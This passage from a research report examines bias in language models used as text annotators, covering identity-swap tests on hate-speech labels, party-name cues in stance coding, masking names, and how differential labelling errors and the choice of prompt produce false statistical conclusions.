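Before any control for wording, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of the 13 false alarms about Black people were reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. HateCheck includes such sentences only for some groups. On templates that all seven groups share, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points (confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8), or between three and four of the 96 non-hateful sentences.

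Most of the apparent difference therefore came from the choice of test sentences, not the name of the group. The difference can still matter in practice, because a collection of real posts may contain many reclaimed slurs, and GLM would wrongly flag some of them as hate about Black people. An identity swap shows whether the name alone changes the label, but researchers also need error rates on the kinds of text they plan to study.

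### Can the same words mean different things?

The test assumes that a template means the same thing for every group, which may not be true. "Women like you" can mean women who behave as you do, which makes the remark partly an attack on one person's conduct, whereas "trans people like you" more readily suggests that being trans is the complaint. Similarly, "that woman" is a common way to refer to someone whose gender is irrelevant, but few people would write "that trans person" unless they thought it mattered that the person was trans.

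Models may also handle remarks addressed to one person differently from general statements. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 made more errors on directed hate than on general hate in HateCheck, while Llama 2 and Falcon each did about equally well on both.

Ambiguity cannot explain everything, because Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general. To measure how much it explains, a researcher could recalculate the excess using only templates about groups as a whole. The researcher could also give people the same sentences, showing each person only one version of a template. If people also see less hate in "women like you" than in "Muslims like you", part of the gap reflects how people understand the phrase.

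The sentences are also short, artificial and mostly blunt. Subtler posts require more judgement, and the gaps could be larger or smaller for them. HateCheck has been public for five years, so the models may have been trained on it.

### Target effects in real comments

Sachdeva and Boudol, whose Rasch analysis of nine models is described earlier in this report, tested whether labels depended on the target in real comments, without swapping any names. They used 5,990 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. At least four people had labelled each comment, and at least 75% of them agreed on a single target. The targets were 14 groups defined by gender, race or ethnicity, religion, or sexuality.

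Comments about different groups have different wording, so the researchers compared the models' answers for each comment with the hatefulness score it had received from people. They then added a term β to the Rasch equation for each combination of model and target, which measures how much the model's severity changes when a comment is about that target. If β is positive, a comment about the target has to be more hateful than usual to get a high answer from the model, and if β is negative, it can be less hateful.

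Of the 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about six. All nine models had lower thresholds for comments about Muslims, and most had lower ones for comments about Jews. Thresholds for comments about gay people were generally higher. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds than expected and the less capable ones had lower ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 varied most with the target.

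These terms measure departures from human raters, who may themselves be biased. Suppose a comment about Muslims would score 1.5 for hatefulness if raters applied the same standard to every group, but they tolerate more hostility towards Muslims and score it 1.0. A model that applied the same standard to every group would then have a β of −0.5 for Muslims. Its odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers would be 1.6 times the odds predicted from the human score, so it would look biased. A model that copied the human bias exactly would have a β of zero.

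Differences in content could also produce these terms. If comments about Muslims often mention terrorism, and models rate such comments as more hateful than people do, β would be negative even if the word "Muslim" had no effect. With thousands of comments, even small departures can be statistically significant. The analysis shows which combinations of model and target deserve attention. Swapping the group names in a sample of those comments could then show whether the group itself affects the label.

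### Seven systems and 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, used a much larger set of artificial sentences. Each sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, a call for hostility or harm. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, with only the group changed. They tested seven systems: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Mistral Large, and moderation tools from OpenAI, Mistral and Google.

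On a scale from 0 to 1, the average hate score was 0.82 for sentences about sexual orientation groups, 0.79 for racial groups and 0.77 for gender groups. It was 0.58 for groups defined by class, 0.56 for those defined by education and 0.50 for those defined by interests, such as animal rights activists. These lower scores are not necessarily errors, because many definitions of hate speech don't cover these groups, and the researchers deliberately gave the systems no definition.

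Scores also varied between systems. For identical sentences about "woke people", the average ranged from 0.42 for OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.94 for Mistral's. For sentences about Christians, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.97. These gaps are hard to interpret because the systems use different scales. Some scores express confidence that a text breaks a rule, while Google's tool measures toxicity. Mistral's tool gives high scores to nearly all the hateful sentences and flags a text only if it scores above about 0.63, whereas OpenAI's threshold is about 0.40.

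Comparing groups within one system avoids this problem. Fasching and Lelkes estimated the score at which each general-purpose model switched from "not hate speech" to "hate speech", and found that this threshold depended on the group. For Mistral Large, the threshold was about 0.4 for sentences about Christians and 0.5 for sentences about Asians. The model would therefore probably label a sentence with a score of 0.45 as hate speech if it was about Christians but not if it was about Asians. A researcher who asks for both a score and a label should test both, since either can depend on the target. Mistral Large also often refused to score sentences containing slurs, so its results for those groups are less reliable.

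Some of the swaps in this study change the correct answer. Mistral's tool scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03. Praise for the Klan is not equivalent to praise for nurses, so a high score is not clearly a mistake. Slurs pose a similar problem because they are insults even in sentences that sound positive, such as "All [slur] are great people." Claude scored such sentences with anti-Black slurs between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's tool scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. A difference between swapped sentences can count as an error only when the groups are interchangeable under the codebook.

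The study shows that the target changes the scores, but not which scores are right, because it had no human ratings for comparison. The researchers are now adding human ratings, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. The models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Where the results agree and clash

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services on four existing datasets, and some tests swapped identity terms. The services relied heavily on words such as "black" to predict hate. They over-flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that challenge hate, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people. They also missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQ people. This kind of hate avoids slurs and often names no group.

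The table compares the main findings for four targets.

| Target | Wang and Song: same sentences | Sachdeva and Boudol: real comments | Other studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Two of four models missed clearly more hate, and a third slightly more | Not among the main trends | Lowest average AUC in *Navigating the digital spectrum* |
| Muslims | No clear excess of misses | Lower thresholds in all nine models | Over-flagging in Hartmann and colleagues |
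| Gay or LGBTQ people | No clear excess of misses | Mostly higher thresholds | Over-flagging and missed implicit hate in Hartmann and colleagues; highest average AUC in *Navigating the digital spectrum* |
| Black people | No clear excess of misses; slight over-flagging by GLM | Direction depended on the model's capability | Over-flagging in Hartmann and colleagues |

Across the studies, labels can depend on the target, and the size of the effect varies by model. Wang and Song, and Hartmann and colleagues, both found that reclaimed slurs cause false alarms. The findings differ more on which groups are affected, partly because the studies measure different things. The results for gay people are compatible if models rank comments about them well but flag them only at a higher level of hostility, because AUC depends only on the ranking, while the Rasch term also reflects the threshold.

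A service that relies on identity words can also make opposite errors about the same group, flagging harmless texts that contain those words and missing hateful texts that don't. A single average for the group could hide both errors.

The two studies may differ on women because they used different kinds of sentences. Wang and Song's misses included many remarks about "women like you" or "these women", while Fasching and Lelkes used only general statements with "all" or "some" and found high average scores for gender groups. But that average covers nine gender terms and seven systems, so one of the systems could still have a gap for women.

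None of these studies tests whether the label depends on who wrote the text, and a model could have that bias even if swapping the target never changes its labels. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found such a bias. They trained classifiers on labels from models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3, and the classifiers wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than tweets in Standard American English.

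### Has anyone run the swap for warmth and competence?

No published experiment seems to have changed only the target of a text and measured how a model's warmth and competence labels change, though several studies come close.

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) come closest to this test in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*. They put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 political sentences and asked seven models for the sentiment towards the person named. The labels changed with the name. The models favoured left-wing politicians and disfavoured far-right ones, and larger models had stronger and more consistent biases. Replacing real names with plausible fictional ones partly reduced the bias. But sentiment is a single scale from negative to positive, so it cannot show whether a name makes someone seem colder or less able to the model.

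The most closely related ratings come from Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*. They took 11,270 Reddit posts about a conflict between the writer and one other person, and used GPT-4o to rewrite each post with every combination of the two people's genders. Four models then judged whether the writer was at fault. Changing a gender altered 5% to 19% of the verdicts, and 64% to 73% of those changes favoured women. The other person's gender had a larger effect than the writer's. Making the other person a woman multiplied the odds of blaming the writer by 2.7 to 9.2.

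For 15% of the posts, the models also rated the other person on scales from 1 to 10. When that person was a woman, ratings of sympathy for her rose by 0.42 to 0.50 points, and ratings of her agency (control over the situation) fell by 0.15 to 0.22. This resembles the stereotype of women as warm but less powerful, although sympathy for someone is not the same as finding that person warm. The effects are small but in the same direction for all four models.

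This bias in favour of women does not necessarily contradict Wang and Song's finding that models miss hate against them, because the two studies used different tasks and had no models in common. A model could readily label someone's conduct as hurting a woman and still not label an insult as an attack on women. The direction of a bias on one label is therefore a poor guide to its direction on another.

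*How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) studied a quality closer to warmth. Fourteen models and 198 people rated the people in six short profiles on how likeable and easy to be with they seemed. Changing the names and pronouns had no significant effect. On a scale from 1 to 7, the models' average rating was 4.22 for the original profiles and 4.21 for the swapped ones.

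This comparison could easily miss a gender bias. The original set was balanced between men and women, so the swapped set was too. If every profile gained 0.3 points when it described a woman, both averages would rise by 0.15 and the difference between them would still be zero. A separate test, which changed only the pronouns in a profile of "Alex Wilson", does not have this flaw, but it used only one profile. The averages were 5.39 for "he", 5.28 for "she" and 5.32 for "they", and the differences were not significant. Mahmud and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are free of gender bias.

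Two other studies measure warmth and competence in how models judge people, rather than in how they label text. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) changed identity cues on matched résumés and counted words related to agency, competence and warmth in models' reasons for hiring decisions. For senior candidates, 48 of 130 racial contrasts in agency and warmth were significant, but only 27 of these fitted stereotypes and the other 21 went against them. Di, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, asked six models to rate people from 34 Chinese regions without giving them any text about those people. For every model and trait, the highest and lowest regional ratings differed by at least one point on a five-point scale, and ratings varied more for competence traits than for warmth traits. These differences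 could affect how the models label text, but the study doesn't test whether they do.

### A swap test for warmth and competence

The test for hate speech needs one change to work for ratings. Instead of marking each label right or wrong, the researcher compares the scores directly:

b(g) = average over all texts of [ s(t, g) − average of s(t, h) over the other groups h ]

Here s(t, g) is the score for text t when its target belongs to group g. The table shows invented competence scores for four posts about a mayor. Each post has two versions, one with a woman's name and one with a man's.

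| Post | Woman | Man | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the flood response | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| Calls the mayor ruthless but effective | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Says the mayor bungled the budget | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Announces a speech | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average difference is −0.5, so the model rates the woman half a point less competent, on average, for the same conduct. If the difference for the budget post were +1, the average would be zero even though the target's gender changed half the scores. The researcher should therefore report both the signed average and the average size of the differences, ignoring their sign.

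Ayesh and colleagues' dataset, W&C-Sent, is a natural source of texts, but the target can't be swapped in every post. A post about Hillary Clinton's emails makes little sense with Donald Trump's name in it, and readers know things about both politicians that affect its meaning. Posts about women that concern maternity leave or feminism don't work with men as the target. Posts about unknown or invented people, and general statements about groups, are better suited to swapping.

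Several precautions follow from the studies above.

- **Use many texts and several names per group.** If the differences between versions have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 requires about 125 texts. A single name can also suggest an age, class or ethnicity, so an effect of one name may not be an effect of gender.
- **Check what else the swap changes.** In Sharma and colleagues' posts about couples, changing one person's gender also changed whether the couple was of the same sex. In posts that were not about romance, the effect of the other person's gender remained in all four models, but it was smaller.
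- **Label the same version twice.** When Sharma and colleagues repeated identical requests to Qwen-32B, 92% to 94% of verdicts matched the most common one. At that rate, two identical runs could differ on up to about 15% of posts, a large part of the 19% that changed with gender. Random changes should favour each gender about equally often, so the direction of the changes is better evidence than their number.
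- **Keep versions of one text together in the analysis.** Ten versions of one post are not ten independent posts.

The researcher also has to decide what difference would count as an error. If the codebook defines the score as what the writer expresses, and the two versions express the same thing, the scores should be equal. If it defines the score as how a typical reader would see the target, the scores may differ. Readers might find a blunt woman colder than an equally blunt man, and a model that predicts this is correct. In the second case, the researcher needs human ratings of both versions, with different people rating each, as in Mahmud and colleagues' study. The difference between the model's scores for the two versions should then match the difference between people's ratings.

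## Whether the model labels the text or what it already associates with the people in it

An identity swap can show that a label depends on the target, but not why. One suspected cause is inherited bias, in which the model relies on its associations with a group, a politician or a party when a post gives little evidence for a label.

A simple calculation shows why thin texts would be the most affected. Suppose that a model, before reading a post, treats the odds that it portrays a surgeon as competent as 2 to 1, and the odds for a cleaner as 1 to 2. The post then multiplies the odds by the strength of its evidence:

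odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of evidence

If the post describes someone solving a hard problem, and this evidence multiplies the odds by 50, the odds become 100 to 1 for the surgeon and 25 to 1 for the cleaner. The probabilities are then 99% and 96%, so both get the same label. If the post contains nothing about ability, the probabilities stay at 67% and 33%. Language models may not calculate labels this way, but any annotator that combines expectations with evidence will show a similar pattern.

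Competence labels may be the most influenced by what the model already associates with the target, because many posts never mention what the target can do. This is an inference from how little evidence the posts contain, not an experimental result. In W&C-Sent, neutral labels were especially common for competence, and people agreed least about it. A clear "not expressed" option could also protect competence labels from the model's associations if the model uses it properly.

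### What models associate with groups

Models can reproduce common stereotypes when asked about them. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked 97 people and three older models how society views seven groups, including women, men, gay men, lesbians and nonbinary people. People, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all rated women highest on warmth and men highest on competence, and their ratings of the other groups followed a similar pattern. The models' average ratings were more favourable overall, falling between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, while people's ranged from 2 to 4. Gemini 1.5 Flash, unlike the others, tended to rate warmer groups as less competent.

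Because the question was about society's view, a match with people shows that a model has learned the stereotype, not that it applies the stereotype to individuals. Di and colleagues' study of 34 Chinese regions comes closer to measuring a model's own associations, since the prompt asked for its "default impression" of each region's residents. In all six 2026 models, regions with higher warmth ratings tended to have lower competence ratings. The rank correlations ranged from −0.16 for GPT-5.4, which could be due to chance, to −0.56 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Competence ratings also rose closely with regional economic output, with an average correlation of 0.81, while warmth ratings tended to fall, with an average of −0.33.

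The models largely shared these associations. Di and colleagues found that correlations between models averaged 0.88 for competence and 0.76 for warmth. If the associations affect labels, a vote across several models would therefore not remove the effect.

Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, distinguish a stereotype's direction, or how high or low a group scores on a dimension such as warmth, from its representativeness, or how much of the stereotype concerns that dimension. They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to list characteristics that American culture associates with many groups. Its words for engineers and musicians implied similarly high competence, but far more of the words for engineers were about competence. Across all groups, direction explained only about 5% of the variation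 in representativeness for warmth and 6% for competence.

This distinction suggests two ways an association could distort labels. A model might rate engineers as more competent than musicians, or it might more often give posts about engineers a positive competence score when the correct label is "not expressed". Both errors would raise the average score for engineers, but the second could be identified only from the share of posts given a competence label. Nicolas and Caliskan did not test labelling, so both errors remain possibilities to check.

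Models also associate groups with more than warmth and competence. In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024), three models listed 50 characteristics for each of 87 groups, and warmth and competence accounted for 54% to 63% of the answers. Other answers concerned status, beliefs, appearance or health. These associations could influence labels indirectly. For example, people tend to see high-status groups as competent, so a model that associates a group with wealth might give that group a higher competence score even if it doesn't directly associate the group with ability.

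### From holding an association to using it

None of these studies shows that stereotypes change the labels a model gives. A model can have learned that people stereotype cleaners as unskilled and still label a post about a cleaner correctly, as a careful human coder can. Evidence that associations affect labels has to come from experiments that change only the person described and keep the rest of the text the same.

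As a control in their test of politicians' names, Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a name for each politician that fitted the same gender, birth year and country of origin. Most of the political bias in the sentiment labels disappeared when the invented names replaced the real ones, so the main cause was probably what the models had learned about the politicians themselves rather than these traits. The models still labelled sentences slightly more favourably when they contained women's names, and slightly less favourably when they contained Russian or other non-Western names.

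Party information inside a model can affect what it writes. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the American Congress to find a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text with an AUC of 0.945. Strengthening or removing this pattern while the model was writing shifted its output systematically. The experiment did not measure whether the pattern also affects how the model labels text.

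### The party-cue experiment

The clearest comparison with human coders comes from an experiment on Austrian politics. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) took 200 statements about immigration from election manifestos, removed all party names, and then randomly added one of four party names to each statement or left it without one. Ten coders judged whether each statement conveyed a positive or negative stance on immigration and multiculturalism, or was neutral or unclear. For example, the statement "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might begin with "We Greens" instead of "We".

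Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, all now superseded. Each model labelled all five versions of every statement in separate calls at temperature 0. The researchers repeated this ten times and used the most common label. The table compares the labels given with each party name to those given with no party name. The People's Party figure is calculated from the published coefficients.

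| Party named | Position | Human coders | Four models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | Left | More positive | "Positive" up 13.9 points |
| Social Democrats | Centre-left | No clear effect | "Positive" up 6.7 points |
| People's Party | Centre-right | No clear effect | "Negative" up about 2 points |
| Freedom Party | Far right | More negative | "Negative" up 17.2 points |

The abstract of the original study reports the opposite result for the Freedom Party. This appears to be a mistake, because the coefficients that Vallejo Vera and Driggers reproduce show more negative labels.

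People reacted only to the two outer parties, whereas the models also reacted to the Social Democrats. The contrast is weaker for the People's Party. Its effect on the models was statistically significant only in analyses that allowed for differences between statements, and even there, chance could explain the gap between the model and human estimates.

*LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), the published version of the study, found that statements labeled neutral without a party name were the most likely to change label when one was added, as the gap-filling explanation predicts. With the Social Democrats' name added, GPT-4o switched 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative, while human coders switched about equally often in each direction. With the Freedom Party's name added, the models labeled statements that already seemed negative as negative nearly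 100% of the time, compared with 80% for people.

Some of this difference may come from the study's design. Each person saw only one version of a statement, so differences in the labels between versions also reflect differences between coders. Each model labelled every version, with little random variation. Human labels would therefore look less consistent even if people and models gave the party name the same weight.

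The effect also depended on the topic. The researchers added party names to 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive subjects, and found no systematic difference between the parties. This suggests that the models drew on what they had learned about each party's position on immigration, rather than treating everything from the Freedom Party as negative.

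The Llama models gave almost identical labels across the ten runs but changed them when the party name changed, so repeating the prompt would not have revealed the effect of the name. Overall agreement with people could also hide this effect, because agreement varied by party. GPT-4o's alpha with the human coders was 0.68 for statements with the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 for those with the Freedom Party's.

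### Why another figure is three times as large

The 2024 version also reports that the Green name raised positive labels by 45.6 points, compared with 22 points for people. This figure comes from the same labels as the 13.9 points but from a different statistical model. Both use ordered logistic regression, which places each statement on a hidden scale from negative to positive. In its simplest form, the probability of a positive label is

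P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(c − b))

Here c is the point on the scale above which the label is positive, and b is how far the party name moves the statement along that scale. Without a party name, b is 0.

| | b for the Greens | c | Positive, no party | Positive, Greens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring differences between statements | 0.56 | 0.33 | 42% | 56% |
| Allowing for differences between statements | 2.19 | 1.78 | 14% | 60% |

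The first row, 13.9 points, is roughly the change across all 200 statements, including many so clear that no party name would alter their label. It suits a researcher who wants to know how much the party name changes a whole collection. The second row, 45.6 points, is a better guide to what happens to an ambiguous statement, because it describes one in the middle of the scale. Without a party name, the models would label such a statement neutral about 77% of the time, so there is a lot of room for the name to change the label.

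The human figure of 22 points comes from the second kind of analysis, so it should be compared with 45.6, not 13.9. Even that comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the regression measures b relative to the random variation in the labels, and labels from ten people probably vary more than labels from four models at temperature 0. If so, the same shift in judgement would produce a smaller b for people.

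### Newer models

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) describes a related test in which models vote for or against real parliamentary motions, and only the party named as the proposer changes. The Dutch version uses 15 party names. For each party, an index measures whether the model supports motions more or less often than when the prompt names no party. The party names affected the votes, and the effects partly depended on the model.

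However, voting on a motion is a different task from labelling its stance. A model could interpret a motion the same way under every party name and still vote differently because it is biased towards one party. In the Austrian experiment, the models were instructed to report the stance a statement conveyed. A direct replication would give current models the same statements and instructions.

The stated author of a text can also affect how a model evaluates it. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) told models that identical texts were written by a particular language model or a person of a particular nationality, and found systematic bias in their evaluations. This is a reason to check the effect of author names and account descriptions as well as the name of the target.

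### Is the party name bias or information?

A party name can be evidence about what a statement means. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could be a promise of help or a threat. A reader who knows the speaker's party can better guess which is meant. On this view, a model that ignored the name would lose useful context.

People sometimes used political knowledge even when the text didn't name a party. One statement called for an annual assessment of how many immigrants Austria needed and with what qualifications. The models tended to label it neutral, while the human coders labelled it negative. Vallejo Vera and Driggers suggest that the coders recognised a theme of Austrian anti-immigration politics. The models' label was more literal but arguably less informed.

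As with identity swaps, whether the name should affect the label depends on how the codebook defines the label. The name should not matter if the label records what the words express, but it is relevant if the label records what the speaker probably meant or how an informed reader would understand the statement. The Austrian coders had to say whether "this statement" conveyed a positive or negative stance, an instruction that allows both interpretations.

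Even when the codebook allows context, the model's associations with a party or politician have to be accurate. A party may have changed its position since the model was trained, or a member may disagree with the party. The name should also matter less as the text becomes clearer. Some studies can't use this context at all. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether the Freedom Party has softened its position on immigration needs labels that don't rely on the party's earlier position.

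The experiment cannot show whether party names make the labels more or less accurate in ordinary use, because the researchers assigned the names at random and at most one of the four names on each statement was the true one. Although relying on names that are usually false is a mistake, real names may help a model label statements correctly. A researcher could test this by having a model label each statement twice, once with its real party name and once with no name, and comparing both labels with those of experts who had read the whole manifesto.

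### Hiding the name

One way to make the label depend more on the text is to hide the name. In Elbouanani and colleagues' study, replacing politicians' names with invented ones made the labels more consistent and slightly improved accuracy in most cases. But they chose sentences that would stay true and grammatical if one politician replaced another. Names carry little necessary information in such sentences, so the result is weak evidence about posts whose meaning depends on who the target is. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that replacing names removes some context.

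Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, show that anonymizing text can cause a serious loss of information. They used language models to predict credit downgrades from financial texts, and the models did markedly better with the original texts than with versions that hid names and numbers. Knowledge of later events did not explain the difference. Hiding the details had removed useful information and changed how the models interpreted the rest of the text. Hiding names alone might remove less information, and a social media post may depend on such details less than a financial report does.

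Automatic masking is also incomplete. The software used in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), which removes names from training text, missed 10% to 13% of the mentions it was supposed to hide. Descriptions such as "the 44th President" can identify someone without a name, and pronouns reveal gender. A post about Hillary Clinton's emails would still be recognisable with "Person A" in place of her name. To check the masking, a researcher can ask the model to guess the target of each text in a masked sample. If it often guesses correctly, the masking has not removed the association.

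Masking the target works worst when the target is a social group. A post about maternity leave is still recognizably about women without the word "women", and hiding a slur may remove the hostility that the label should record. For an individual, an invented name is often better than a blank because it keeps the sentence natural. However, the remaining differences in Elbouanani and colleagues' results show that invented names carry associations too. Averaging the labels over several invented names would reduce the influence of any one name.

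### Telling the model to ignore it

Instructions take less work than masking and keep the text intact, but there is little evidence that they are enough. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers told their four models not to take the party into account, the party names still influenced the labels in a similar direction and by a similar amount. For the Greens and Social Democrats, the shift towards positive labels was somewhat larger than with the original prompt. Asking the models to answer as an average citizen, or as one with little information, didn't remove the effect either.

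Finance researchers face a similar problem when they want a model to assess old documents without using its knowledge of later events. According to *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025), Sarkar and Vafa (2024) found that telling a model to use only information from before a given date did not completely prevent it from using later information. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a researcher should test this by keeping the instruction and changing the name in the text.

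### Labelling with and without the name

A third option is to label each text twice, once with the name and once without it. This doubles the number of model calls, but a pilot sample may be enough to show whether the name matters. If the two labels match, the researcher can keep the original text. If they differ, the next step depends on the codebook. A study of what the words express can use the label from the version without the name, as long as that version is still intelligible. A study of how readers understand the text needs human labels for the version with the name, to check whether the name affects people and the model equally.

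When adding a party name changes a statement's label, the change does not show which label is right. For example, a model may label a statement neutral without a party name and negative with the Freedom Party's name. It may have relied on a stereotype, or it may have recognised a familiar political phrase that makes no sense without its source. Reading a sample of the statements whose labels changed, or adding a false party name, can help to separate these cases. If the label follows the false name even when the wording clearly contradicts that party's usual position, the model is giving the name too much weight.

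For warmth and competence, a more direct test uses texts that express nothing about the target. A researcher could collect 200 announcements such as "Reyes speaks at the library at six", insert names or occupations from each group in the study, and count how often the model gives a score instead of "not expressed". Every score is an error, because the announcement contains no evidence for it. The researcher could also ask the model, in a separate call without any text, to rate how warm and competent each group is likely to be. If the errors match those ratings, for example with more positive competence scores for engineers than for musicians, the model is probably basing its scores on what it already associates with the group.

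## Using the labels in a statistical analysis

Researchers usually compare groups, periods or platforms using thousands of labels, so the effect of labelling errors on the comparison matters more than whether any single post is labelled correctly. Errors that are equally common in both groups usually make a real difference look smaller. Errors whose rate or direction differs between the groups, known as differential error, can make a difference appear where there is none.

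### A false finding from an accurate model

Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 posts about Muslims and 10,000 about women to find out which group receives more hostility. In truth, 20% of the posts about each group are hostile. The model catches fewer of the hostile posts about women, by 8.3 percentage points, which is the gap that Wang and Song measured for one model in September 2026. The share of posts that the model reports as hostile is

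reported share = hostile share × catch rate + non-hostile share × false alarm rate

| | Posts about Muslims | Posts about women |
|---|---|---|
| True hostile share | 20% | 20% |
| Catch rate | 93% | 84.7% |
| False alarm rate | 3% | 3% |
| Reported hostile share | 21.0% | 19.3% |

The usual test divides the reported gap by its standard error:

z = (0.2100 − 0.1934) / √(0.2100 × 0.7900 / 10,000 + 0.1934 × 0.8066 / 10,000) = 0.0166 / 0.0057 = 2.9

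A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so the researcher would report that Muslims receive more hostility than women, by 1.7 points with a margin of error of 1.1, although the true gap is zero. If 100 teams repeated the study with new posts and the same model, about 83 would find a significant difference, compared with about five if the labels were correct.

Collecting more posts makes this worse, because the false gap stays at 1.7 points while the margin of error shrinks. With 100,000 posts per group, z would exceed 9.

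The model in this example labels about 95% of the posts correctly. Camuffo and colleagues warn that even this level of accuracy does not protect the analysis if the errors are related to the variables under study. Such errors can also hide a real gap between groups. If 22% of the posts about women were hostile, the model would label 21.0% of the posts about each group as hostile. If it instead detected 84.7% of the hostile posts about each group, two equal groups would still look equal, and a real gap of five percentage points would appear as 4.1 points.

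The same applies to comparisons unrelated to hostility. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads medical records to find side effects of a treatment. Its error rate has to be the same for patients who received the treatment and those who did not. Different models make different errors, so the estimated effect will also depend on which model the researcher chose.

### How often conclusions change

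In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a study would reach a different conclusion with model labels than with human ones. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science research, including ones on hate speech, stance and political ideology, and collected 13 million labels from 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two sets of texts. One was that British Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones.

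They ran each test with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels showed one, or showed one in the opposite direction.

| | Wrong conclusions overall | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
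| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The overall figure is half the sum of the other three, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Labels from the strongest models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases. Labels from the smallest models did so in about half, which is hardly better than random labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

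High accuracy did not prevent these errors. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 93% and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Passing the alternative annotator test, which compares a model with individual human raters, did not guarantee correct conclusions either.

The 31% includes some changes few researchers would call serious. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model labels give 0.06, the conclusion counts as wrong even though the estimates may be nearly identical. False positives were most common, at close to 70%, when the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05. But errors were also frequent far from the threshold, and the overall figures changed little when Baumann and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

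All 18 models are from 2025 or earlier, and their answers were limited to 20 tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. Current models may well do better on average, but the gap in the worked example came from a 2026 model, so newer models can still make differential errors.

### Choosing the result by choosing the prompt

A researcher who wants a particular result can try several models and prompts and report only the combination that produces it. In Baumann and colleagues' study, at least one combination produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it for 98.1% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models to choose from, false positives were possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses without a difference.

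These figures are high partly because there were many combinations to choose from. With 90 independent tests, each with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 99%. The 94.4% therefore applies to someone who deliberately searches through the combinations for a false positive, while the 31% is the risk for someone who picks one combination without looking at the results.

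Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. That analysis compared broad types of prompt, such as those with and without examples, or with brief and detailed instructions. A researcher can still get more false positives by switching between wordings that are equally risky. Suppose one wording produces false positives for hypotheses 1 and 2, and another for hypotheses 3 and 4. The choice between them explains none of the variation in risk, but a researcher who can use either one can get a false positive for any of the four hypotheses. This fits the earlier experiments, in which paraphrases changed many labels without changing average agreement with people.

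The analysis also included accuracy as a separate factor, so if a prompt helps by raising accuracy, that benefit is attributed to accuracy rather than to the prompt. All the factors together explained only 15% of the variation, and the rest could include the unpredictable effects of particular wordings on particular hypotheses. A researcher can't ensure a correct conclusion by choosing a recommended type of prompt.

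### Correcting the result with human labels

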